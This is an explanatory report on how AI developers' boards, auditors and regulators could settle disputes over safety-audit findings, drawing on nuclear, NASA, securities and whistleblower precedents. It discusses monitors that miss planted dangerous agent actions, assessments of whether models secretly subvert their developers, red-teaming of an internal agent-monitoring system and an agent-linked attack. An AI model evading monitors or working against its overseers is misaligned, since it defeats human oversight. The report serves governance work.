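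Lawmakers have good reasons to set a high threshold for reporting. Every report takes up officials' time, and a state that received thousands of minor ones could overlook the serious ones, much as the Supreme Court warned that shareholders could miss important facts among trivial ones. A board has fewer models to watch and can act before anyone gets hurt, so its threshold should be well below the legal one and should cover anything the company has to report to a state.

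SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but does not define "material". It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. In the monitoring example, management's claim of a 1% miss rate might qualify until the auditors report 8%. If the claim concerned a catastrophic risk and management repeated it afterwards without mentioning the audit, management's defence would be much weaker. This would give management a legal reason to take the finding seriously, but also a reason to dispute it before it reached the final report.

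## How a dispute over materiality is settled inside the company

Management sometimes has good reason to dispute a finding. Auditors can misread a log or test a model under unrealistic conditions, and they may overrate a gap because they found it. But executives can dispute a sound finding just to keep a launch on schedule. A company therefore needs a procedure that gives both sides a fair hearing and produces a decision before the launch date.

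### What the two sides disagree about

An executive who calls a finding immaterial could mean several different things. In the monitoring example, where the monitors missed eight of the 100 dangerous actions that the auditors planted, management might object in any of these ways:

| Dispute over | What management argues | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Another system caught three of the eight | Checking the records or repeating the test |
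| Probability | The misses are real but very unlikely to lead to harm | More evidence, or estimates from people with no stake |
| The standard | The limit covers public releases, and only employees will use this model | A ruling from whoever wrote the limit |
| Acceptable risk | The auditors are right about the danger, but the launch is worth it | A decision by whoever has the authority to accept the risk |

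Disputes over test results and disputes over acceptable risk need different people to settle them. Engineers can repeat a test to check how many actions the monitors missed, and a vote by the directors won't change that number. But engineers have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should bear. Directors can accept a risk on the company's behalf.

People sometimes also dispute a test when their real disagreement is about how much risk to accept. A head of research who wants to launch may find it easier to attack the auditors' test than to admit thinking the risk is worth taking. The board can ask management whether it would delay the launch if the auditors' figures were right. If management would launch anyway, the dispute is about acceptable risk, and weeks of retesting would not settle it.

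A ruling on the standard also affects later models, so it matters who can make exceptions. Under NASA's governance policy (2023), only the level of the organisation that set a requirement can approve an exception to it, unless that level has delegated the power. Staff must also tell the next level up and keep a record. If an AI developer followed the same rule and its board had set a limit on undetected actions, the chief executive could not avoid the limit by deciding that it didn't apply.

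### What the audit standards require

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* require auditors who disagree with management about the results of an audit to discuss them and try to reach a shared understanding. If they can't, the auditors don't have to change the results unless there is a valid reason. They must follow an established method that lets both sides state their positions and reasons. A similar rule covers disagreements about what management should do in response to a finding.

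A separate standard covers risk acceptance, a decision by management to live with a known risk instead of reducing it. It applies when the chief audit executive concludes that management has accepted a level of risk that exceeds the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take. The chief audit executive must raise the matter with senior management and, if that does not resolve it, escalate it to the board. The chief audit executive is explicitly not responsible for resolving the risk.

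The auditors have done their duty once the board knows, even if the board does nothing. The standards set no deadline for the board's answer and do not require the company to pause the risky activity in the meantime.

The rule on risk acceptance doesn't fit disputes over materiality well. An executive who thinks a finding is trivial sees no serious risk to accept, so may never sign a statement that the company accepts one. The auditors also have nothing to compare the risk with if the board has never decided how much danger from the company's own AI agents it will tolerate.

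The accounting firm Grant Thornton advises companies to agree with the board on how to document and communicate any decision to accept risk beyond the company's risk appetite. An AI developer's board could go further and treat every rejected finding as an accepted risk. An executive who wanted to dismiss the auditors' 8% figure would then have to sign a statement accepting the consequences if it was right.

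### A procedure with deadlines

A board could build the IIA's rules into a procedure that takes ten working days. The time limits here are only illustrative:

1. **Before the audit:** The auditors, management and the board's committee agree on the criteria in writing, including any result that would delay a release.
2. **Days 1 to 3:** The auditors share a draft, and management corrects factual errors, with evidence for each correction.
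3. **Days 4 and 5:** The two sides write one short paper that states the agreed facts, the disputed point, each side's position and the evidence that would change its mind.
4. **Days 6 and 7:** The chief executive accepts the finding and fixes the gap, or rejects the finding with written reasons.
5. **Days 8 to 10:** If the auditors still think the finding is material, a board committee hears both sides and decides.
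6. **The same day:** The company secretary records the decision, the reasons, who accepted any remaining risk and when the committee will look at it again.

Sharing the draft with management is the riskiest step, because management can press for softer wording before any director has seen the finding. The company can limit this risk by letting management correct facts but not change the grade. Management could show that the monitors missed seven actions instead of eight, but it could not change "material" to "minor". The auditors should also keep the first draft and a list of changes, which the committee could ask to see.

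Each deadline needs a rule for what happens if it is missed. If management doesn't reply by day 3, the draft should go forward as it stands. If the auditors can't finish a test in time, they should report what they have and say how uncertain it is. Without these rules, whichever side benefits from delay has a reason to ask for more time.

The chief executive's step should settle most disputes, since many gaps are easy to fix. But the chief executive should not be able to keep a finding from the committee. An unnecessary item takes perhaps an hour of the directors' time, while a serious finding that never reaches them could do far more harm.

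Written reasons make the decision easier to check later. If management argued that the chance of harm was 1%, the committee can compare that forecast with how often harm occurred across many such decisions. A record also protects directors who accepted a reasonable risk and were unlucky. The committee could add a condition that reopens the case, such as a doubling in the number of people using the model.

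Ten days is too long if an agent is already attacking somebody's servers. In an emergency, the chief audit executive should call the committee's chair at once and can leave the paperwork until afterward.

A governance audit normally covers the escalation procedure, but someone other than the company's own auditors should check it, because those auditors are a party to every dispute it handles.

### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

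The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has one of the best-documented procedures for technical disagreements. Employees can use its non-concurrence process to object to a draft, or file a differing professional opinion to object to a position the agency has already adopted.

A directive from NRC (2023) sets out the steps for settling a disagreement. The employee describes the agency's position and the disagreement in writing. A programme manager screens the filing and may try to broker a quick agreement, with a goal of ten working days. If that fails, the employee helps set up a panel of experts who had no part in the issue to review it. A senior manager, usually the head of an office or region, reads the panel's report, decides and gives the employee reasons.

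The employee can appeal to the executive director for operations, who runs the agency's staff. The commissioners, the NRC's closest equivalent to a board of directors, hear an appeal only if it concerns an office that reports directly to them. Managers therefore normally make the decision, with independent expertise from the panel.

Employees rarely use the procedure. In the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), a review panel counted 47 filings since 1994. It judged 13 valuable enough to deserve recognition, and the agency had already recognised six of those. It recommended awards for two employees whose filings had changed and improved regulatory decisions. Other filings may also have changed decisions, since the panel was looking for people to reward and did not publish a full count of outcomes.

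NRC (2014) reported another 28 filings since 2004, 24 of which had led to a decision. It surveyed the 12 filers who still worked at the agency, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. These results probably make the process look better than it is, since the survey left out anyone who had quit. In a survey of all staff, 18% worried that filing could harm their careers and another 46% were unsure.

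A low number of filings is hard to interpret, because staff might be settling their disagreements informally or might be afraid to file. For this reason, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review for the NRC, warned against measuring success by the number of filings. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. Employees who had filed mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while the managers who decided cases mostly complained about the time they took. An AI developer's auditors and executives will probably split the same way.

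The managers had a point about time. The 2023 directive allows 135 working days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, which comes to about ten months. An AI developer could release two more major models in that time.

In March 2026 the NRC announced that it aims to decide differing professional opinions much faster, in 11 to 21 working days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff who review a case work on nothing else until they finish, and they don't reopen questions the agency has already answered. The non-concurrence process used to take 59 working days, but two trials averaged 7.5. Two cases are too few to judge the quality of the answers, but they suggest that a ten-day procedure is feasible.

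The agency also now screens each filing for its safety significance and puts more resources into the important ones. This is sensible in general but awkward in a dispute over materiality, because the two sides disagree about how significant the finding is, and screening the filing as minor largely decides the case. At an AI developer, the auditors' own grade should determine how much attention a finding gets until the committee rules on it.

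### Formal dissent at NASA

Under NASA's policy, a team member can agree with a manager's decision, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. A formal dissent is a substantive disagreement that the person considers important enough for higher management to review. Mere preference does not count, and NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of slides archived in 2008, lists "The other alternative is better" among the complaints that fall short.

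The two sides first write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations. They present these jointly to the next level of management. A dissatisfied dissenter can keep appealing, as far as NASA's administrator, and any authority who rejects the dissent must explain why. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* point out that preparing the case together is useful even if it doesn't resolve the dispute, because it gives the next manager a clear question to decide.

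NASA also accepts a safety risk only if the independent technical authorities agree that it is acceptable, the programme's manager formally accepts it, and the people who would be in danger, such as astronauts, agree to take it. Nobody can get that agreement from everyone a misused AI model might hurt, which is a good reason to have someone other than the executives accept the risk on the public's behalf.

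Disputes can continue outside the procedure. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) call this "churn" in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard centre. It happens most often when a programme has accepted a risk and people still strongly disagree, but nobody files a dissent that would force an answer. It can also happen when someone delays a decision by threatening to file. A deadline for filing would help with both problems.

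There is little data on how often formal dissent changes a decision. NASA's slides mention numerous examples of dissents that led to changes but give no total. Harrison noted that NASA's only performance measure was a set of questions in its safety culture surveys. *Stifling Dissent*, a study by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found few public success stories from dissent channels at American agencies in general.

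### What happened with Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Several of its thrusters failed on the way, and NASA had to decide whether to bring the astronauts home in it. According to The Space Review, officials said during the debate that there was nothing to dissent from because NASA had not yet decided. NASA eventually decided to bring the capsule back empty, and officials called the decision unanimous.

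The later investigation found a much less orderly debate. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes its conclusion that programme leaders kept signalling they were ready to accept the risk while technical questions remained open. NASA's technical authorities felt that the leaders undervalued or ignored them, and getting more analysis before the final decision required intervention from above. One person compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill".

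A right to dissent from decisions is of limited use while managers are still working towards one. At an AI developer, the auditors should be able to start the time limit for settling a dispute as soon as management acts as if it has decided, for example by announcing a launch date.

NASA also failed to apply its own threshold afterwards. It defines a Type A mishap, its most serious class of accident, partly by a damage threshold of $2 million. That classification triggers an independent investigation and brings the accident to the administrator's attention, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), NASA's administrator told staff that the costs of the Starliner incident had exceeded the threshold a hundredfold, yet NASA had still not declared a mishap. Concern for the programme's reputation influenced that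 choice, and the programme at first investigated itself.

A board can't rely on a numerical limit to prevent disputes. NASA had chosen its limit in advance and the case was clear, but people with an interest in the answer could still decline to apply it. Auditors rather than management should therefore be the first to judge whether a result exceeds the board's limit.

### Who should have the casting vote

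At both agencies, the most senior manager normally makes the final decision in a dispute. An AI developer has to choose whether to give that decision to management, the auditors, outside experts or the board.

Management knows the most about the model and can decide fastest. But it gains from a release while other people bear much of the danger, so it is a poor judge of which risks are acceptable. It can reasonably make the final decision on findings that the auditors grade as minor.

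A casting vote would compromise the auditors in the same way as a veto would. They might also hold up too many releases, since they would be blamed for an accident but get little credit for a launch. The auditors should still have the final say on whether the board hears about a finding.

An outside panel can bring expertise that neither the auditors nor the directors have. But its members would need to see sensitive material, and if management chose and paid them, they would raise the same doubts as any other consultant. The board could appoint a pool of experts in advance and let each side reject one name. The panel should answer a narrow question of fact or probability, such as whether the safeguards fail more than 16% of the time. It should not decide whether society should accept the risk of an attack, because expertise in cyberattacks gives its members no particular authority on that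 question.

The board would settle the remaining disputes, which are about the standard and about acceptable risk. At OpenAI, they could go to the board committee that can already stop a release, while other companies would have to give a committee that power. Executives who sit on the board should not vote in these disputes. If the committee splits evenly, the more cautious option could apply until the full board meets.

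The committee should be free to reject the panel's answer, because otherwise the panel would in effect make the decision. But the committee should have to give its reasons in writing. Harrison found a similar rule at the US Food and Drug Administration, where a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation must explain why in a memo.

### What happens to the release in the meantime

If a release goes ahead unless the board stops it, management can win a dispute by stalling. If any objection stops a release, the auditors have a temporary veto, and executives may try to keep them away from a model until after launch.

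Events at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona illustrate the first problem. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The plant's licence let the reactor run for up to ten days with one generator. The NRC approved requests to extend this limit to 21 days and then 62, and some of its staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals. The NRC's 2002 review panel had recommended closing such cases within 120 calendar days, so even a review that met that goal could finish well after the 62 days were over, when it could only improve later decisions.

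The non-concurrence process gives more protection because it applies earlier, while a document is still a draft. But Harrison notes that managers could sign the disputed document before the review was complete if they had a "compelling reason". Harrison recommended that they first coordinate with the office that runs the process. An AI developer would need a stricter version, because some managers would consider a competitor's launch a compelling reason.

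A reasonable default is an automatic hold that expires. It would apply only to findings that the auditors grade as material, and would end after the procedure's ten working days unless the committee ended it sooner or extended it. The committee could track how many holds turned out to be justified, which would discourage the auditors from using them carelessly.

The default should also depend on how easily the company can reverse its decision. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so a limited release to a few customers may be an acceptable compromise during a dispute. It can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Pausing an internal test usually does little harm, and OpenAI would have lost very little by pausing the evaluation that its on-call staff let continue in June 2026.

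### Narrowing the dispute

Suppose that holding a model for 20 working days would cost $200 million and give the company time to remove a danger completely. If the company releases the model now, there is some chance *p* of an accident that causes a loss of $5 billion. The same break-even rule applies as for an expensive fix, so the hold is worth its cost if:

*p* > $200 million ÷ $5 billion = 4%

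Management puts the chance at 1% and the auditors put it at 10%:

| Chance of the accident | Expected loss from releasing now | Cost of the hold | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (management) | $50 million | $200 million | Release |
| 4% (break-even) | $200 million | $200 million | No difference |
| 10% (auditors) | $500 million | $200 million | Hold |

The two estimates differ by a factor of ten, but the parties only need to settle whether the figure is above or below 4%. The decision would not change if management raised its estimate to 3% or the auditors lowered theirs to 5%.

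They can narrow the question further by breaking the estimate into steps. Suppose both sides agree that there is a 50% chance of a serious attempt to misuse the model, and a 50% chance that an attempt which gets past the safeguards causes the $5 billion loss. They disagree only about *f*, the chance that the safeguards fail. The overall chance is then:

*p* = 0.5 × *f* × 0.5 = 0.25*f*

Management's 1% implies that *f* is 4%, and the auditors' 10% implies that it is 40%. The break-even value of *f* is 4% ÷ 0.25 = 16%. The two sides are now disputing how often the safeguards fail, which people can test, instead of the probability of a catastrophe.

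For example, outside hackers could make 20 realistic attempts to get past the safeguards. The two sides could agree beforehand to hold the release if four or more attempts succeed and to go ahead otherwise. The chance of a hold is less than 1% if management's 4% is right, and the chance of a release is less than 2% if the auditors' 40% is right. If the true figure is close to 16%, the test could easily lead to the wrong decision, but the mistake would do little harm because holding and releasing would be about equally good.

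The test is worth a short delay. At $10 million a day, three days of testing cost $30 million. Suppose the board thinks each side is equally likely to be right. The average of the two estimates is 5.5%, so without the test the board should hold the model for the full 20 days, at a cost of $200 million. With the test, the expected cost is still $200 million if the auditors are right, but $80 million if management is right ($30 million for the delay plus an expected loss of $50 million). The average is $140 million, so the test saves about $60 million on average.

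The calculation can also show that the parties don't need to settle their dispute. If the hold removed only 30% of the danger, the break-even chance would rise to about 13%. Even the auditors' estimate of 10% would then be too low to justify the hold, and both sides should look for a better fix.

### Where money is a poor measure

The break-even figure depends on whose losses count. Suppose the accident would do $5 billion of damage to the public, but the company could pay only $1 billion before going bankrupt. For the company, the break-even chance is then $200 million ÷ $1 billion = 20%. Even if management and the auditors agreed that the chance of an accident was 10%, the company would still expect to profit from a release that was bad for everybody else. This is another reason for the board to count harm to anyone.

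Much of that harm has no agreed price. Directors can put a dollar value on a death, as governments do in road safety decisions, but a small change in that value could reverse their conclusion. They may also reasonably treat 1,000 deaths in one attack as worse than 1,000 separate accidents, or refuse to impose a danger on people who get nothing in return. Some losses, such as permanently losing control of an AI system, can't be given a dollar value.

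Directors are not always allowed to consider what a hold would cost. Under OpenAI's agreements with two states, for example, its company directors could not weigh $200 million of lost profit against the danger. They could consider whether a delay would harm the company's mission, such as by keeping a useful medical tool from patients.

In these cases a board can set the break-even chance directly. It might decide not to release any model with more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing mass deaths, whatever the launch is worth. The auditors and management then have the same kind of narrow question to settle, whether the model's chance is above that limit, and they don't need a dollar figure to answer it.

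### Two opposed cases before a lay board

A committee could ask a neutral expert to investigate a dispute, or it could hear the best case from each side. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why hearing two partisans can produce more information than relying on one neutral investigator.

A simplified version of their model shows the reason. Suppose a board will choose a limited release unless it gets good evidence for a full release or for a hold. Good evidence for both cancels out, and the board stays with the limited release. A search for evidence on either side succeeds with probability *x*. The investigator gets a reward *w*, such as a better reputation, only if the report changes the board's decision.

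An investigator who searches on one side changes the decision with probability *x*. One who searches on both sides changes it only if exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The second search therefore adds only this much to the expected reward:

2*x*(1 − *x*)*w* − *xw* = *x*(1 − 2*x*)*w*

Now suppose that the board hears two advocates and rewards each of them if the decision goes their way. An advocate wins if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, so searching is worth:

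*x*(1 − *x*)*w*

If *x* is 0.4, a search is worth 0.24*w* to each advocate, three times the 0.08*w* that the second search is worth to the neutral investigator. An investigator who has already found a strong argument for one side has a reason to stop that an advocate doesn't have, because evidence for the other side would only cancel that argument.

The result depends on the board being unable to reward effort directly. If the board could see how thoroughly an investigator had examined both sides, it could pay for that instead. Part-time directors usually can't see this, so the model suits them fairly well.

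Management naturally argues for a release, but internal auditors are supposed to be objective, and an audit head who gained by winning disputes would have a reason to exaggerate. The company can have the auditors report their evidence neutrally and ask someone else, perhaps a member of the expert pool, to argue for a hold. This would matter most when the auditors are unsure, because the directors might otherwise hear a confident case for the release and a hesitant one against it.

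Advocates may also hide evidence that hurts their case, so the committee could require both sides to hand over all their test results. It should also pay for tests that the advocate for a hold asks for. A team of five can't compete with a research division that has hundreds of engineers and controls the computers, so without that support the directors' decision would depend as much on each side's budget as on its arguments.

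Directors may lack the expertise to judge between two technical cases, but hearing from both sides can partly make up for this. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition between interested parties can reduce how much a decision-maker needs to know, because each party has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. A director who doesn't know how to test a monitor can still notice when management has no reply to the other side's question about why management tested only routine actions.

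This answer fails if both sides share a blind spot, as OpenAI's security staff and a team of security auditors might have before the Hugging Face attack. It also fails if the directors simply believe the better speaker. A committee is harder to mislead if at least one member understands the technology, and the outside panel can take any question the directors can't follow.

Directors who remain unsure still have a way to decide. In the earlier example, let *q* be their confidence that management's 1% is right and the auditors' 10% is wrong. Releasing the model is the better choice only if the average of the two estimates, weighted by that confidence, is below the break-even chance:

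*q* × 1% + (1 − *q*) × 10% < 4%

This holds when *q* is above two-thirds. Directors should therefore hold the model even if they think management is slightly more likely to be right, because an accident would be much worse than the delay.

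## When the dispute goes outside the company

Directors may side with management over a finding that the auditors consider serious, or may themselves have approved the conduct the auditors object to. The IIA's standards give the chief audit executive no higher authority inside the company to appeal to. Auditors who discover a breach of the law must report it to whoever the law and company policy specify, but a gap in a safety test often breaks no law. In that case, the auditors can accept the board's decision, resign or look for someone outside the company who will listen.

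A leaked finding about a weak safeguard could show attackers what to target, and executives who expect leaks will tell the auditors less. Laws and contracts that allow disclosure outside the company therefore usually limit who can receive a finding and how much the public learns.

### An outside auditor's report to the regulator

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, lets the outside firm that audits a company's accounts take a matter beyond the board. It does not apply to internal auditors. If the firm concludes that someone at the company has probably broken the law, it must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.

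A stricter procedure begins if the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the firm expects to resign or depart from its standard audit opinion as a result:

1. The firm reports its conclusions directly to the board.
2. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and send the firm a copy of the notice.
3. If the copy does not arrive, the firm must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns.

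The directors can't stop this by disagreeing, because the firm's own conclusion triggers the deadline. The law also protects the firm from private lawsuits over what it writes in the report.

The public learns much less than the SEC, which keeps the notices confidential, as it does its investigative files. But if the audit firm resigns, a listed company must announce the resignation within four business days and describe any recent disagreements about the accounts. The firm then states in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's description.

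Accounting firms rarely use the procedure. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, counted about 30 reports in the procedure's first seven years. Boards may fix most problems to avoid a report, or firms may avoid reaching the conclusion that would require one because they usually want to keep the client.

Few disputes about AI safety would qualify, because the act must be illegal and material to the accounts. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 would be very small for a company with billions in revenue. Lawmakers could copy the mechanism, but they would have to base it on danger to the public instead of an effect on profits. An AI developer would then have one business day to tell a regulator about an unresolved material finding, and its outside assessor would report the finding if the developer did not.

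Internal auditors can also go to the SEC as whistleblowers. The agency pays informants 10–30% of what it collects in large cases. It normally excludes internal auditors from these awards because finding problems is their job, but they can qualify starting 120 days after they tell the audit committee. That wait is slightly longer than the usual gap between major AI model releases. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties whose company had failed to act.

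### Who decides that a complaint is urgent

In 2019 American intelligence officials had a dispute much like one over materiality. A federal law lets intelligence employees take a complaint to Congress if it is an "urgent concern", which includes a serious or flagrant problem in running an intelligence activity. The employee files the complaint with an inspector general, an independent official who investigates the agencies from inside. If the inspector general finds it credible, the director of national intelligence has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.

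On 12 August 2019 an employee complained that President Trump was using his office to seek Ukraine's help in the 2020 election. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, judged the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire consulted Justice Department lawyers, who concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern because the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Maguire did not at first forward the complaint to Congress.

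Atkinson could not release the complaint himself, but in September he told the committees that it existed and that he disagreed with how Maguire was handling it. The House committee issued a subpoena, the dispute became public, and Congress received the complaint on 25 September, 30 days after Maguire had. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

The Justice Department's reading of the law was arguable, and Maguire was following legal advice. The problem was that the agency's leadership could overrule its independent inspector general on whether outsiders would hear the complaint. About 70 inspectors general signed a letter warning that this would discourage whistleblowers. In 2022 Congress gave the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

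An AI developer could give its chief audit executive a similar right to tell a regulator that an unresolved finding exists, without describing it. The notice would reveal no dangerous details, and management could not block it by arguing that the finding was minor. It would work only if the regulator could demand the details. Atkinson's letter worked because the committee could issue a subpoena, whereas customers or journalists who got such a notice could only ask questions.

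### California's protection for employees

SB 53 protects AI company employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes auditors who examine safety tests. Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another protected employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's AI safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

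An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send each person who makes a report monthly updates on what the company is doing about it. The company must show the reports and its responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it. A quarter is a long time in AI development, but the requirement gives directors some information that management did not choose to send them.

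The law does not include journalists or outside assessors among the people to whom employees can report. An employee who took a concern to METR would have to rely on other laws for protection. This matters more since OpenAI dismissed a safety researcher who says the only reason it gave was his communication with METR. The law also doesn't cover reports of lesser dangers, unless the company has broken one of the law's rules.

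The attorney general can investigate a report and demand documents, but the public will see only an annual summary, which starts in 2027 and omits names and details of individual cases. For an internal unit, the main benefit is bargaining power, because an executive who wants to suppress a finding about a possible catastrophe has to consider that any of the auditors can lawfully send it to the state.

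### The September pledges and the White House accord

Embedded assessors could in principle remove the need for a whistleblower, because outsiders would see the evidence themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees. Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI.

Testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't check those procedures by examining only the model.

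At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- **Controls:** The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
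- **Internal team:** Employees check whether those controls work and see that someone fixes any problems.
- **Outside auditor or evaluator:** An independent organisation checks the same controls.
- **Board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from both the internal team and the outsiders, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is the closest thing to an American commitment to independent units at AI developers. Under it, outside auditors supplement the internal team rather than replace it. But a company could probably satisfy the accord even if management controlled the team's pay and careers, as long as the team's reports reached the committee.

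The accord is not a law and does not give any official the power to demand a report. It also does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or set a single method of testing, so the companies keep control over who examines them and how.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It linked them to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements differ a good deal:

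| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
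| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than assurance. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens when employees use the models, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. The intellectual property exception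 is broad because OpenAI's research methods are among its most valuable secrets.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to about confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio reported that if someone not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably discourage an employee who wants to complain about management.

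Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alert, Apollo can look for the alert in the monitoring records. If the records don't settle the matter and OpenAI declines to attest to the engineer's account, Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

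The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and a published rumour is hard to correct. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, including redactions of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess those conclusions.

The assessors' remedy in a dispute is mostly publicity. They can't make OpenAI hand over a document, but they can tell the public that something is missing. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency".

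The public learns more from a refusal when the company rarely refuses harmless requests. Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI for 100 attestations, 20 of which concern real problems. OpenAI declines 18 of those 20, and also declines 24 of the 80 harmless ones because they involve trade secrets. Of the 42 refused requests, 18 (about 43%) concern real problems, compared with 20% of all requests. If OpenAI instead declines 64 of the harmless requests, the share falls to 18 of 82, or 22%, and readers learn almost nothing from a refusal. A company that keeps nearly everything confidential can therefore refuse the important requests without looking suspicious, even if it never intended that.

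### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many AI safety researchers think the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Mikita Balesni recalls that during his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment. Tomek Korbak believes OpenAI wants to quietly walk back the promise. Both have a personal dispute with the company, but people without one have made similar complaints. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves both the individual members of the assessment teams and the employees they speak to.

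Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments directly examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this is an internal auditor's main job. The assessors might find that a model behaves deceptively, but nobody has asked them to check whether the chief executive overruled the Safety Advisory Group or whether staff escalated last month's alerts.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to meet employees not on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Nathan Calvin considers METR's scope extremely narrow but thinks the agreements are a reasonable first step.

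The first public dispute came within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the entire scope of the assessment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned initial access. Chen said Apollo had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. He also said he was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the outcome while talks continued.

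Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Nightingale, the safety group Sydney Von Arx founded, predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If the two sides had agreed beforehand on a neutral person to decide questions of scope, they might not have needed to argue on social media.

More access would not help outside investigators much without time to use it. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An internal unit works at the company all year and could have sorted the records before the researchers arrived.

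Short visits can still be useful when the question is narrow. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An internal auditor could commission such a test and then check whether OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities.

### METR and Anthropic disagree about a threshold

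Anthropic and METR had a more precise dispute, over whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross a threshold the company had set for itself. That threshold is reached when AI lets Anthropic make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject in May, when it reviewed the company's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence from after the model's release, but thought the company's own evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one.

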